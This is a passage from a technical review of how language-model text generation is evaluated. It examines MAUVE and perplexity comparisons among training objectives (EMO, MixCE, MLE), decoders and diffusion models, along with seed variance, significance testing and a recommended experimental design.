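| WikiText-2 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
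| WikiText-103 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| WebText | 75.5 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| Penn Treebank | 76.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| WritingPrompts | 83.6 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| AG News | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

EMO has the highest MAUVE score in all 12 comparisons. It beats MLE by an average of 6.2 points with GPT-2 and 4.3 with OPT-125M, while TaiLr and MixCE stay within 2.3 points of MLE. This consistency across two pretrained models and several kinds of text is good evidence that EMO improves MAUVE on short continuations.

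The size of the gain is less stable. On AG News, EMO leads MLE by 9.9 points with GPT-2 but by only 2.7 with OPT-125M. The two EMO models score almost the same, 84.9 and 84.8, so the difference comes from the MLE models. EMO's largest gain is 10.0 points, on WikiText-2 with GPT-2. The gain is half as large on WikiText-103, which has the same test articles and about 50 times as many training samples.

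GPT-2 gets little visible advantage from being tested on WebText, its own training domain. Its MLE version scores 75.5 there, compared with 74.7 for OPT-125M. The WritingPrompts test set has only 1,047 texts, and small sets tend to raise MAUVE, so the high scores on it don't show that stories are easier to imitate.

### MixCE's large lead in one paper and small lead in another

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MixCE, report a MAUVE score of 0.93 for MixCE and 0.67 for MLE, using GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. Ren and colleagues report scores out of 100 on WikiText-103, with 77.6 for MixCE and 77.1 for MLE. Both groups used ancestral sampling, but on the 100-point scale MixCE leads by 26 points in the first paper and by half a point in the second.

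| Setting | MixCE paper | EMO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and continuation | 50 + up to 512 tokens | 20 + 80 tokens |
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | Best of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Training texts | 50,000 | 1.8 million |
| Passes over the training data | 5 | 3 |
| MAUVE, MLE | 0.67 | 0.771 |
| MAUVE, MixCE | 0.93 | 0.776 |

The mixing weight η controls how far MixCE departs from MLE. MixCE multiplies the loss on each training token by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability the model assigns to that token. At η = 1, every token has weight 1, so the objective is MLE. Smaller values of η reduce the weight of tokens with low q.

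| η | Weight at q = 0.02 | Weight at q = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MLE) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 7.7 |

Within the range that Ren and colleagues searched, MixCE treats likely and unlikely tokens almost equally, so a result close to MLE's is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues searched from 0 to 0.99 and chose 0.1 for all three model sizes on Wikipedia and values from 0.3 to 0.7 on their other datasets.

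Ren and colleagues used the same range for TaiLr, whose weight γ has the opposite effect to MixCE's. By the formula in their paper, TaiLr equals MLE when γ is 0. At γ = 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.9 already counts about 33 times as much as one with a probability of 0.02. The search therefore covered only mild versions of MixCE and strong versions of TaiLr, and a wider search might have produced better scores for either.

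Text length is a second possible explanation. The MixCE paper scores whole texts, which end wherever the model stops. An 80-token limit removes most differences in how texts end and how long they are. When Zhang and colleagues compared 100-token fragments, MixCE and MLE tied at 0.92 for this model and dataset, even with η = 0.1. EMO's near-tie on short continuations is consistent with that result.

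The choice of η may also have favored whole texts, because Zhang and colleagues selected it by MAUVE on a development set with the 512-token limit. On Wikipedia, the selected model had a test-set perplexity of 35.04, 30 percent higher than MLE's 26.98. On web pages and stories, where they chose η = 0.5 for GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose by only about 1 percent and MixCE led in MAUVE by 0.02 to 0.04. The large lead on Wikipedia thus came with a much stronger departure from MLE and a much worse fit to human text.

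Neither paper separates the effect of the mixing weight from that of length. A researcher could do so by training MixCE on the same Wikipedia texts with η = 0.1 and η = 0.7, then scoring both models and MLE on 80-token continuations and on whole texts. If η = 0.1 clearly beat MLE at 80 tokens, the narrow search in the EMO paper would be the main reason for MixCE's small lead there. If it beat MLE only on whole texts, most of the original lead would come from length, endings or errors that appear later in a text.

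## How many runs to make and what their spread means

Ren and colleagues tested MixCE on WikiText-103 with GPT-2, and it beat MLE by half a MAUVE point out of 100. A lead that small could come from the random choices in the experiment, and repeating the sampling step averages out the effects of only some of them.

### Four sources of variation

A MAUVE score depends on four random choices:

- The training seed sets the order of the training texts and other random steps in training. Two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned with the same objective but different seeds end up with different model distributions.
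- The sampling seed determines which continuations a trained model generates.
- The prefixes are a sample of the human texts that the researcher could have used. Another sample would give another score.
- The clustering seed sets the starting centers for k-means, so the same texts can get slightly different scores.

ROUGE-1 doesn't use clustering, so only the first three sources of variation affect it. Test-set perplexity varies only with the training seed and the choice of human texts.

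The effect of the training seed can differ greatly between methods. Wald, who also tests diffusion models on molecules, trained each model twice. For one method, the share of valid molecules averaged 90.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. For another, it averaged 55.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so its two runs differed by almost 8 points. Fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 may vary less, because every copy starts from the same weights, but a researcher has to train several copies to find out.

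### Why more sampling cannot replace more training

Suppose a researcher trains S copies of a model with different seeds and makes R runs with each copy, always on the same prefixes. Let σ_T² be the variance in score between training seeds and σ_R² the variance between runs of one trained copy. The variance of the overall mean is

Var = σ_T² / S + σ_R² / (S · R)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The standard error is the square root of the variance above. The table uses invented standard deviations of 2 MAUVE points between training seeds and 1 point between runs.

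| Training seeds | Runs per seed | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.58 |

A thousand runs of one trained copy measure that copy very precisely, but they give no information about how another copy would have scored.

Training costs more than sampling, so 15 training seeds may be too expensive. If training one copy costs C times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per seed is

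R = (σ_R / σ_T) · √C

With the invented standard deviations and C = 10, this gives 1.6, so one or two runs per seed are enough and the rest of the budget should go to more training seeds. If the two standard deviations were swapped, about six runs per seed would be best.

### What published averages cover

Pillutla and colleagues (2021) show one standard deviation over five seeds. They evaluated models that OpenAI had already trained, so this spread cannot include variation between training seeds. It is still suitable for comparing decoders on a given model. Zhang and colleagues average three runs in the MixCE paper, which compares training objectives, so training variation matters there.

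Ren and colleagues report EMO's results as averages of five runs over three seeds, but do not say whether the seeds vary the training. They give p-values but no standard deviations, so readers cannot work out either term of the variance.

For news text from LM1B, Wald reports one training seed and three generation seeds per model. Each generation seed produces 5,120 texts, and MAUVE compares them with the same 5,120 human texts every time. Wald's main model scored 0.904 on MAUVE with a standard deviation of 0.006, and a comparison model scored 0.897 with a standard deviation of 0.010. These standard deviations cover only variation between generation seeds, so they cannot show which method would score higher after retraining. An ordinary version of the main model scored 0.202, and variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

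The same paper warns against counting several evaluations of one trained model as separate training runs. When Wald tested 30 combinations of decoding rule and number of steps on the same pair of trained models, one method produced more valid words in all 30. The results show that the advantage holds across decoders, but they all come from one training seed.

### Reading a plus-or-minus sign

The number after a plus-or-minus sign may be a standard deviation or the half-width of a confidence interval, and with few seeds the two differ considerably. Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, report both. They continued training MDLM, the masked diffusion model, with two ways of feeding its earlier predictions back into positions that are still masked. One blends the token vectors along a straight line and the other along the surface of a sphere. These are the MAUVE scores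 with 256 sampling steps, together with the differences calculated from them:

| Seed | MDLM | Straight line | Sphere | Sphere minus straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0252 | 0.0408 | 0.0157 |
| 2 | 0.0150 | 0.0230 | 0.0357 | 0.0127 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 0.0210 | 0.0298 | 0.0087 |
| Mean | 0.0176 | 0.0231 | 0.0354 | 0.0124 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0031 | 0.0021 | 0.0055 | 0.0035 |
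| 95% interval | ± 0.0076 | ± 0.0052 | ± 0.0138 | ± 0.0086 |

With three seeds, the half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean score is 2.48 times the standard deviation. With five seeds it is 1.24 times, and with ten it is 0.72 times. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

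The separate intervals for the two blending methods overlap, as Nigam and colleagues point out, but overlap does not rule out a real difference. Subtracting the scores seed by seed gives an interval from 0.004 to 0.021, which excludes zero. This is still weak evidence of better writing, because all of these scores are close to MAUVE's minimum of 0.004.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the interval includes variation from training as well as generation. Its appendix mentions one trained checkpoint per seed, but elsewhere the paper describes repeating only the generation under three seeds. If each seed covers both training and generation, the spread includes variation from both, and one run per checkpoint is not enough to separate them.

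### The unit in a significance test

Ren and colleagues mark some results as significantly better than MLE, with p below 0.001, but do not name the test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two objectives were equally good. It depends on which observations the test treats as independent.

If the three seeds vary the training, it is a mistake to compare 15 EMO runs with 15 MLE runs as if all 30 were independent, because the five runs from one trained copy share the chance effects of its training. With the invented standard deviations of 2 and 1, a standard t-test on all 30 runs would give p below 0.001 about 16 percent of the time even if the objectives were equally good, rather than the expected 0.1 percent.

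Averaging the five runs for each training seed before testing avoids the mistake and leaves three numbers per objective. A t-test comparing two sets of three numbers gives p below 0.001 only if the difference between their means is at least 8.6 times its standard error. With GPT-2 on Penn Treebank, EMO leads MLE by 3.5 points, and the paper marks this lead as significant. The lead would pass such a test only if the seed averages for each objective had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less.

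That would be surprisingly small. In Wald's experiments, generation seeds alone produced standard deviations of 0.15 to 2.3 points on the same 100-point scale, though with different models. If the standard deviation for GPT-2 were 1 point, averaging five runs would reduce it to 0.45, leaving almost no room for variation between training seeds. The EMO test therefore probably treated individual runs as independent. That was reasonable if the seeds varied only the sampling, but the p-value then applies to those particular trained models, not to the training objectives.

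Consistency across datasets is also evidence. EMO beat MLE in all 12 combinations of dataset and pretrained model. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the probability that one objective or the other would win all 12 would be 1 in 2,048, or 0.0005. But the 12 results are not independent, since each dataset appears twice and the two WikiText datasets share their test articles. The six datasets cover five kinds of text, and the chance of one objective winning all five tosses is 1 in 16. This is much weaker evidence than p below 0.001, but it bears on whether EMO helps on new kinds of text, which is more useful to know. EMO's consistent wins and its average lead of 6.2 points with GPT-2 make a real improvement in MAUVE likely, while MixCE's half-point lead has no comparable support.

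### Clustering seeds

Nigam and colleagues found that MAUVE varied more between seeds than generative perplexity did. For the spherical method at 256 steps, the standard deviation was 16 percent of the mean for MAUVE and 1 percent for generative perplexity. They suspect MAUVE varied more partly because they did not pass a seed to its clustering.

The software's defaults count against this explanation. *Detailed API*, a page of the MAUVE package's documentation, lists a default seed of 25, and Hugging Face's wrapper for the package uses the same default. The starting centers should therefore be fixed even if the user doesn't set a seed.

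MAUVE's clustering can add variation between runs even with a fixed seed. K-means clusters the human and generated vectors together, so a new set of continuations can change all the clusters. To measure the effect of the seed alone, a researcher can score one set of texts with ten clustering seeds and compare the standard deviation of those scores with the standard deviation between runs.

Fixing a single seed makes a score reproducible, but that seed may still give a slightly high or low score. Wald reduces this problem by scoring each set of texts with clustering seeds 25, 26 and 27 and averaging the results. This adds little time, because the slow step is turning texts into vectors, and the package can reuse stored vectors.

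### What averaging and pooling cannot fix

Averaging several runs reduces random error but not bias, such as MAUVE's tendency to be too high in small samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, a model would score 0.85 with 5,000 texts per side, but its scores with 1,000 texts per side average 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The mean of five 1,000-text runs would have a standard error of only 0.007, but it would still be about 0.04 higher than the 5,000-text score.

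A researcher might instead pool the five runs into one set of 5,000 generated texts, but there would still be only 1,000 human texts. With 100 clusters, the clusters are as broad as before, so the MAUVE score stays too high. With 500 clusters, chance gaps in the human histogram lower the score. Copying each human text five times would equalize the counts but leave the same gaps.

The generated sample also provides less information than its size suggests, because five continuations of one prefix share an opening and usually a subject. This loss is easy to calculate for ROUGE-1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between prefixes and 6 points between continuations of the same prefix.

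| Continuations | Standard error of mean ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prefixes, 1 continuation each | 0.32 |
| 1,000 prefixes, 5 continuations each | 0.27 |
| 5,000 prefixes, 1 continuation each | 0.14 |

Treating the 5,000 continuations in the second row as independent would give 0.14, about half the correct value. They provide only about as much information as 1,400 continuations of different prefixes.

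EMO's WritingPrompts test uses 1,047 human stories, fewer than the few thousand that Pillutla and colleagues advise. Five runs produce 5,235 continuations, but the number of human stories stays the same, so MAUVE's default rule still gives about 105 clusters.

The comparison between EMO and MLE on this dataset, 87.4 to 83.6 with GPT-2, is fair in that both models are scored against the same small sample. But the bias may differ between the two models, so the size of EMO's lead is uncertain. More human stories would help more than further runs. Ren and colleagues had 10,000 stories for training, and moving 4,000 of them to the test set would have brought it to about 5,000. A researcher who cannot do this can estimate the bias by scoring random subsets of 1,047 texts from a larger dataset, such as Ren and colleagues' WebText test set of 5,000.

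### A recommended design

1. **Fix the prefixes.** Use about 5,000 human texts and give every model the same prefixes. Hard prefixes then lower all the scores together, which makes differences between models less noisy. If two models' ROUGE-1 scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points across 1,000 prefixes and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 with shared prefixes and 0.45 with separate ones.
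2. **Train several copies.** With the invented standard deviations of 2 and 1 and two runs per copy, three training seeds per objective give a 95 percent interval of about ±4.8 points for the difference between two objectives. Five seeds give ±3.1, and ten give ±2.0. A lead of half a point would remain unresolved in all three cases.
3. **Fix the clustering seeds.** Score every set of texts with the same three seeds and average the results.
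4. **Resample by prefix.** Draw prefixes at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Each time a prefix comes up, include its human text and all its continuations from both models. Recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat a few hundred times. The standard deviation of these differences shows how much the result depends on the choice of prefixes.
5. **Report both spreads.** Give the standard deviation between runs of one trained copy and the standard deviation between training seeds, with the number of each. A significance test should use one average per training seed.

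Wald applies the principle of the fourth step to a test of subject–verb agreement by resampling whole groups of related sentences and keeping each group's results together. Wald notes that the intervals apply to one trained checkpoint per model, so resampling prefixes does not replace training more copies of each model.

Resampling repeats some texts and omits others, which makes MAUVE's histograms noisier and tends to lower its scores, so the spread of the resampled differences is more useful than their average. Pillutla and colleagues say that a MAUVE score takes a few minutes once the vectors are ready. At three minutes per score, 200 resamples for two models would take 20 hours. Keeping the original clusters and recounting the texts in them takes seconds, but it leaves out the variation that comes from clustering.

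The spread between training seeds also needs a correction, because each seed's average still contains some sampling noise. If those averages have a variance of 4.2 and runs with the same training seed have a variance of 1, then with five runs per seed, sampling noise adds 1/5, or 0.2, to the variance of the averages. Subtracting this leaves 4.0, or a standard deviation of 2 points between training seeds.

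## How the choice of decoder changes which model wins

More runs and training seeds make a comparison between two models more precise, but the result still holds only for the decoder that produced the texts. If two training objectives differ mainly in how their models treat unlikely tokens, the model that wins under ancestral sampling can tie or lose under nucleus sampling.

### Errors that truncation removes and errors that it leaves

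Suppose people end the ferry sentence with "dawn" 40 percent of the time, "noon" 30, "six" 20 and "night" 10. Model A uses these four words in the right proportions but gives 1 percent each to fifteen odd words such as "purple". Model B never writes an odd word but uses "dawn" too often. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn each distribution into the human one.

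| | dawn | noon | six | night | Odd words | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, ancestral | 0.34 | 0.255 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model B, ancestral | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model A, nucleus, p = 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, nucleus, p = 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

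Model B wins under ancestral sampling, but model A wins under nucleus sampling. All of model A's errors are in the tail, so truncation removes them. Model B's errors are in its most likely words, so truncation keeps them and makes the model worse by removing "night". Using the same threshold for both models still favors one of them, because p = 0.85 suits model A and p = 1 suits model B.

*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) studies this trade-off for most common ways of altering a model's next-token probabilities, which it calls sampling adapters. The trade-off is between precision, roughly the share of a model's output that people might write, and recall, the share of human text that the model can produce. In the example, nucleus sampling raises model A's precision from 85 to 100 percent and lowers model B's recall from 100 to 90 percent. The study found across several experimental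 designs that adapters raise precision but lower recall.

It also found that measures of text quality correlate strongly with the reverse KL divergence from a reference model. A decoder can therefore score better on these measures while failing to produce some of the kinds of text that people write.

The reverse cross-entropy term in MixCE favors precision, as truncation does. If their effects partly overlap, truncation should help a MixCE model less than an MLE model.

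### MixCE and MLE under both decoders

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sizes of GPT-2 and three datasets. They generated text from the same trained models with both ancestral and nucleus sampling. For nucleus sampling, they tried eight thresholds from 0.85 to 0.99 on a development set, chose the one with the best MAUVE score for each model, then scored the model on a separate test set.

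| Dataset | GPT-2 size | MLE, ancestral | MixCE, ancestral | MLE, nucleus | MixCE, nucleus | Best p, MLE | Best p, MixCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Small | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | Medium | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | Large | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Web pages | Small | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
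| Web pages | Medium | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Web pages | Large | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Small | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Medium | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Large | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under ancestral sampling, MixCE wins all nine comparisons by an average of 0.11. With tuned nucleus sampling, it wins five, ties two and loses two, and its average lead falls to 0.014. For GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia, the lead shrinks from 0.26 to 0.02. On web pages, the small and medium models change order.

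Most of the remaining lead comes from GPT-2 Large on web pages and stories, where the MLE scores are surprisingly low. On web pages, the large MLE model scores 0.87 with nucleus sampling, while the small and medium ones score 0.94 and 0.95. Larger models usually score higher, so one poor training run could explain part of this lead. Training several copies of the large model would show whether it does.

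Tuning the threshold is often enough for someone who only wants better text. In seven of the nine rows, MLE with a tuned threshold scores at least as high as MixCE with ancestral sampling, and tuning requires no retraining.

The choice of decoder changes the models' ranking even more on coherence, which Zhang and colleagues measured by comparing a vector for the prefix with a vector for the continuation. MixCE is closer to the human value in all nine comparisons under ancestral sampling, but in only three with tuned nucleus sampling.

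Differences in diversity, which they measure as the average share of different word sequences within a text, may explain this. Under ancestral sampling, every MLE model produces more diverse text than people do. Truncation makes text less diverse, so it brings the MLE models closer to the human value. MixCE's text is already at most 0.01 above that value, and below it in five of the nine cases, so truncation has little left to correct.

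### The tuned threshold as a measurement

At a threshold of p = 0.85, the decoder can discard up to 15 percent of a model's probability at each step, compared with 1 percent at p = 0.99. MixCE's best thresholds are higher, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that its distribution contains less noise.

The limited search range makes the best values of p imprecise. Two of the MLE models did best at p = 0.85, the lowest value tested, so they might have done better with an even lower one. MixCE always did best at the highest value tested, and the search didn't include p = 1, which is ancestral sampling.

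A high best p can also mean that a model's distribution is too narrow. Model B in the ferry example does best without truncation because it already produces its most likely word too often. MixCE on Wikipedia may have the same problem, since it predicted human text much worse than MLE did and its own text was less diverse than human text. The evidence for a cleaner tail is stronger for GPT-2 Small on web pages, where MixCE predicted human text almost as well as MLE did and matched human diversity more closely. Its best p there was still 0.99, compared with 0.93 for MLE.

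The best threshold p for MLE models also depends on the dataset. It was 0.85 to 0.87 for Wikipedia, 0.93 to 0.95 for web pages and 0.97 to 0.99 for stories. Using p = 0.95 throughout would truncate the MLE models too little on Wikipedia and too much on stories.

### Human ratings of MixCE

Zhang and colleagues collected human ratings only for ancestral samples from GPT-2 Large. For each of 105 prefixes per dataset, three people compared the two models' continuations, considering fluency, coherence, informativeness and whether the text made sense.

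| Dataset | Preferred MixCE | Preferred MLE | No difference | MixCE's MAUVE lead, ancestral | MixCE's MAUVE lead, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 135 | 85 | 95 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Web pages | 139 | 79 | 97 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Stories | 111 | 119 | 85 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Raters preferred MixCE's untruncated text on Wikipedia and web pages (p < 0.01), but this doesn't show that readers would prefer MixCE if each model used its best threshold. With those thresholds, the models' MAUVE scores on Wikipedia are 0.97 and 0.96, so readers might see no difference. MAUVE is an uncertain guide here, though, since its scores didn't match the raters' preferences on stories.

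### GPT-2 Small against GPT-2 Medium

The decoder can also reverse the ranking of two models trained with the same objective. Pillutla and colleagues found such a case among the GPT-2 models they used to validate MAUVE. In the table, human-likeness is the score fitted to raters' choices, and higher is better. Human text has a generative perplexity of 12.6.

| Decoder | GPT-2 size | MAUVE, GPT-2 vectors | MAUVE, RoBERTa vectors | GenPPL | Human-likeness |
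|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | Small | 0.589 | 0.174 | 101.9 | −27.5 |
| Ancestral | Medium | 0.373 | 0.292 | 129.3 | −30.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Small | 0.878 | 0.723 | 23.8 | −15.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Medium | 0.915 | 0.891 | 21.1 | −3.4 |

With the default GPT-2 vectors, the small model leads by 0.216 under ancestral sampling and trails by 0.037 under nucleus sampling. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.018, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap under ancestral sampling.

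The ratings change order too, but they favor the small model only slightly under ancestral sampling. The fitted scores predict that raters would choose its text over the medium model's 51 percent of the time. With nucleus sampling, they would choose the medium model's text 53 percent of the time. The ratings therefore suggest that ancestral sampling cancels the medium model's advantage, while MAUVE suggests that it makes the medium model much worse than the small one.

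With RoBERTa vectors, the medium model wins under both decoders. That test also used shorter texts, so the change of vectors may not be the only reason for the result.

GPT-2 Medium predicts human text better than GPT-2 Small does, so its ancestral samples are probably poor because they include tokens from the low-probability tail of its distribution. Consistent with this, truncation at p = 0.9 divides the medium model's generative perplexity by about 6 and the small model's by about 4.

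### GPT-2 against diffusion models

Comparisons between GPT-2 and diffusion models are especially sensitive to the decoder, because researchers often truncate one model's distribution but not the other's. Kathuria and Kumar (2026) present Glauber-UL2 in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*. The model drafts text from left to right, then resamples each token given all the others, in one or more passes.

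They compared it with scores from *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), the paper that introduced SEDD. The comparison includes SSD-LM, which generates text block by block, using diffusion within each block. All the models continued human-written prefixes.

| Model | Truncation | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.802 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.955 |
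| SSD-LM | None | 0.312 |
| SSD-LM | Logit threshold, 0.95 | 0.919 |
| SEDD Medium | None | 0.957 |
| Glauber-UL2 Medium, one pass | None | 0.959 |
| Glauber-UL2 Medium, three passes | None | 0.966 |

SEDD beats GPT-2 by 0.155 without truncation, but by only 0.002 with nucleus sampling. The decoder matters even more for SSD-LM, which trails GPT-2 by 0.49 when neither model uses truncation but by only 0.036 when both do.

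Glauber-UL2 with three passes leads GPT-2 with nucleus sampling by 0.011. Pillutla and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs for GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling, so a gap this size between two single-run scores could be due to chance. Glauber-UL2 also needs 4,096 model calls for a text of 1,024 tokens, four times as many as GPT-2.

MAUVE scores also depend on settings other than the decoder. GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling scores 0.802 here but scored 0.373 in the 2021 MAUVE study.

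Generative perplexity is harder still to compare. Kathuria and Kumar list these values for texts without prefixes, scored by GPT-2 Large:

| Model | Decoder setting | GenPPL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 12.4 |
| Glauber-UL2 Medium, three passes | None listed | 13.2 |
| Glauber Generative Model | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Plaid | Temperature 0.9 | 19.7 |
| SEDD Medium | None listed | 27.3 |
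| MDLM | None listed | 44.2 |

They conclude that Glauber-UL2 matches GPT-2 Medium. But human text from OpenWebText has a perplexity of about 17 under GPT-2 Large. Both models score below that, so their text is more predictable than human text, and the lower score is not better. A top-p threshold of 0.8 also truncates heavily. In the MAUVE study, GPT-2 Medium's perplexity was 129 with ancestral sampling and 21 at p = 0.9, although that test used prefixes. GPT-2 Medium could therefore rank first or last in this table, depending on the threshold.

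The Glauber Generative Model, an earlier diffusion model that also resamples one token at a time, appears to beat SEDD by 19.5 to 27.3. However, *Glauber Generative Model* (2024), which introduced the model, notes that it was run with nucleus sampling while SEDD and MDLM were not, so the lead could come entirely from truncation.

Numerical precision probably distorts the comparison further. Kathuria and Kumar's value of 44.2 for MDLM is close to the 42.5 that Amin and colleagues measured with 32-bit sampling and far from the 107.1 they measured with 64-bit sampling. If Kathuria and Kumar used 32-bit sampling, MDLM's distribution was also sharpened, even without truncation.

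The choice of decoder also affects claims about speed. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) reports that SEDD needs only 32 steps to generate 1,024 tokens with better perplexity than GPT-2 under ancestral sampling. To match GPT-2 with nucleus sampling, SEDD needs 1,024 steps, the same number GPT-2 takes.

### Temperature and the perplexity–entropy curve

Much smaller changes in temperature can reverse a ranking among diffusion models. Pynadath and colleagues compared MDLM with Duo, which corrupts training text with random tokens instead of masks, and CANDI, which combines discrete and continuous noise. They chose three combinations of temperatures, all between 0.875 and 1, and each produced a different ranking by generative perplexity. The table gives the unigram entropy of texts generated with 32 sampling steps.

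| Temperatures for MDLM, Duo, CANDI | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925, 1.0, 0.875 | 5.46 | 5.58 | 5.35 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.925 | 5.73 | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.95 | 5.38 | 5.56 | 5.64 |

A different model has the lowest entropy in each row. None of the values looks suspicious, because the entropies of human texts vary about as much. If those entropies followed a bell curve, about two thirds would fall between 5.21 and 5.66, and eight of the nine values in the table are in that range. But the 0.48-nat gap between MDLM and Duo in the second row is large. If their true entropies differed by that much, Duo's perplexity would be lower by a factor of 1.6 even if both models were equally far from the scoring model.

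Pynadath and colleagues propose comparing whole curves, which they call generative frontiers. A researcher generates text from each model at many temperatures and plots generative perplexity against entropy, so each point on a curve is one model at one temperature. If two models have the same perplexity, the one with the higher entropy should be closer to the scoring model. If one curve has a lower perplexity at every entropy, its model should be closer throughout the range.

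When models' perplexity-entropy curves cross, the winner depends on where the researcher compares them. Duo had the best perplexity at the typical entropy of human text, but CANDI had the best entropy at the perplexity of human text, about 17.5. Reporting both results is more accurate than naming one winner.

The curves also changed how Pynadath and colleagues saw longer training. For all three models, the curve after 50,000 training steps was almost the same as the curve after a million. A test at one temperature could have shown a difference just because longer training had made the probabilities sharper or flatter. The researchers leave open whether models of this size stop improving so early or whether generative perplexity misses the later improvements.

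The method assumes that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as their true entropy, and Franca and Tong's copying samplers violate that assumption. Temperature is also only one decoder setting. Franca and Tong varied another, the number of sampling steps, for the diffusion models ELF-B and CoBit-M. With more steps, the generative perplexity of both models fell below that of human text, but their energy distance (a measure of how far apart two sets of text vectors are) increased. CoBit-M's samples became more similar to one another, and ELF-B's repeated more tokens.

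In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*, however, ELF-B's MAUVE score rose when the number of steps went from 32 to 64, so whether the extra steps helped depends on the measure.

### Matching entropy at a single point

The same paper, from October 2026, uses a simpler version of the curve method to test its own model, Predictive-State Flows (PSF). PSF first generates a short plan and then writes several blocks of text in parallel. The researchers varied PSF's temperature or nucleus threshold and interpolated its perplexity at an entropy of 5.16, the entropy of ELF-B's texts at 32 steps. PSF's perplexity was 22.8 and ELF-B's was 24.0. A second PSF sampler, whose plans contain less information about the wording of each block, had a perplexity of 19.4.

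These are scores that the researchers measured directly, at settings close to the target:

| Text | Entropy | GenPPL | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.41 | 16.9 | n/a |
| PSF, standard plans | 5.16 | 22.8 | 0.93 |
| PSF, reduced plans | 5.16 | 19.0 | 0.85 |
| ELF-B, 32 steps | 5.16 | 24.0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5.12 | 12.1 | 0.75 |
| Autoregressive model trained on the same data as PSF | 5.15 | 15.4 | 0.95 |

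Matching entropy removes an obvious source of unfairness, but perplexity and MAUVE still give conflicting results. Changing PSF's sampler lowers its perplexity by 17 percent and its MAUVE score by 0.08. GPT-2 Small has the lowest perplexity, well below that of human text, and nearly the lowest MAUVE score.

The target entropy of 5.16 is lower than the human average of 5.41 and just outside the range that Pynadath and colleagues consider reasonable. All the models are therefore writing less varied text than people do, and their order could be different at 5.41. The order could also depend on the number of steps. With 64 steps, ELF-B's perplexity was 19.4 at an entropy of 5.10, so PSF's advantage with standard plans may not hold against ELF-B at this slower setting.

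### Whether decoder settings can game MAUVE

In the MixCE experiments, choosing a nucleus threshold raised GPT-2 Small's MAUVE score on Wikipedia from 0.67 to 0.93 without changing the model. This gain is four times the 0.065 that Gumbel Distillation added to MDLM's score on OpenWebText. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who introduced Gumbel Distillation, claim that researchers cannot hack MAUVE by tuning sampling settings. The MixCE results contradict this claim if it means that such settings have little effect on the score.

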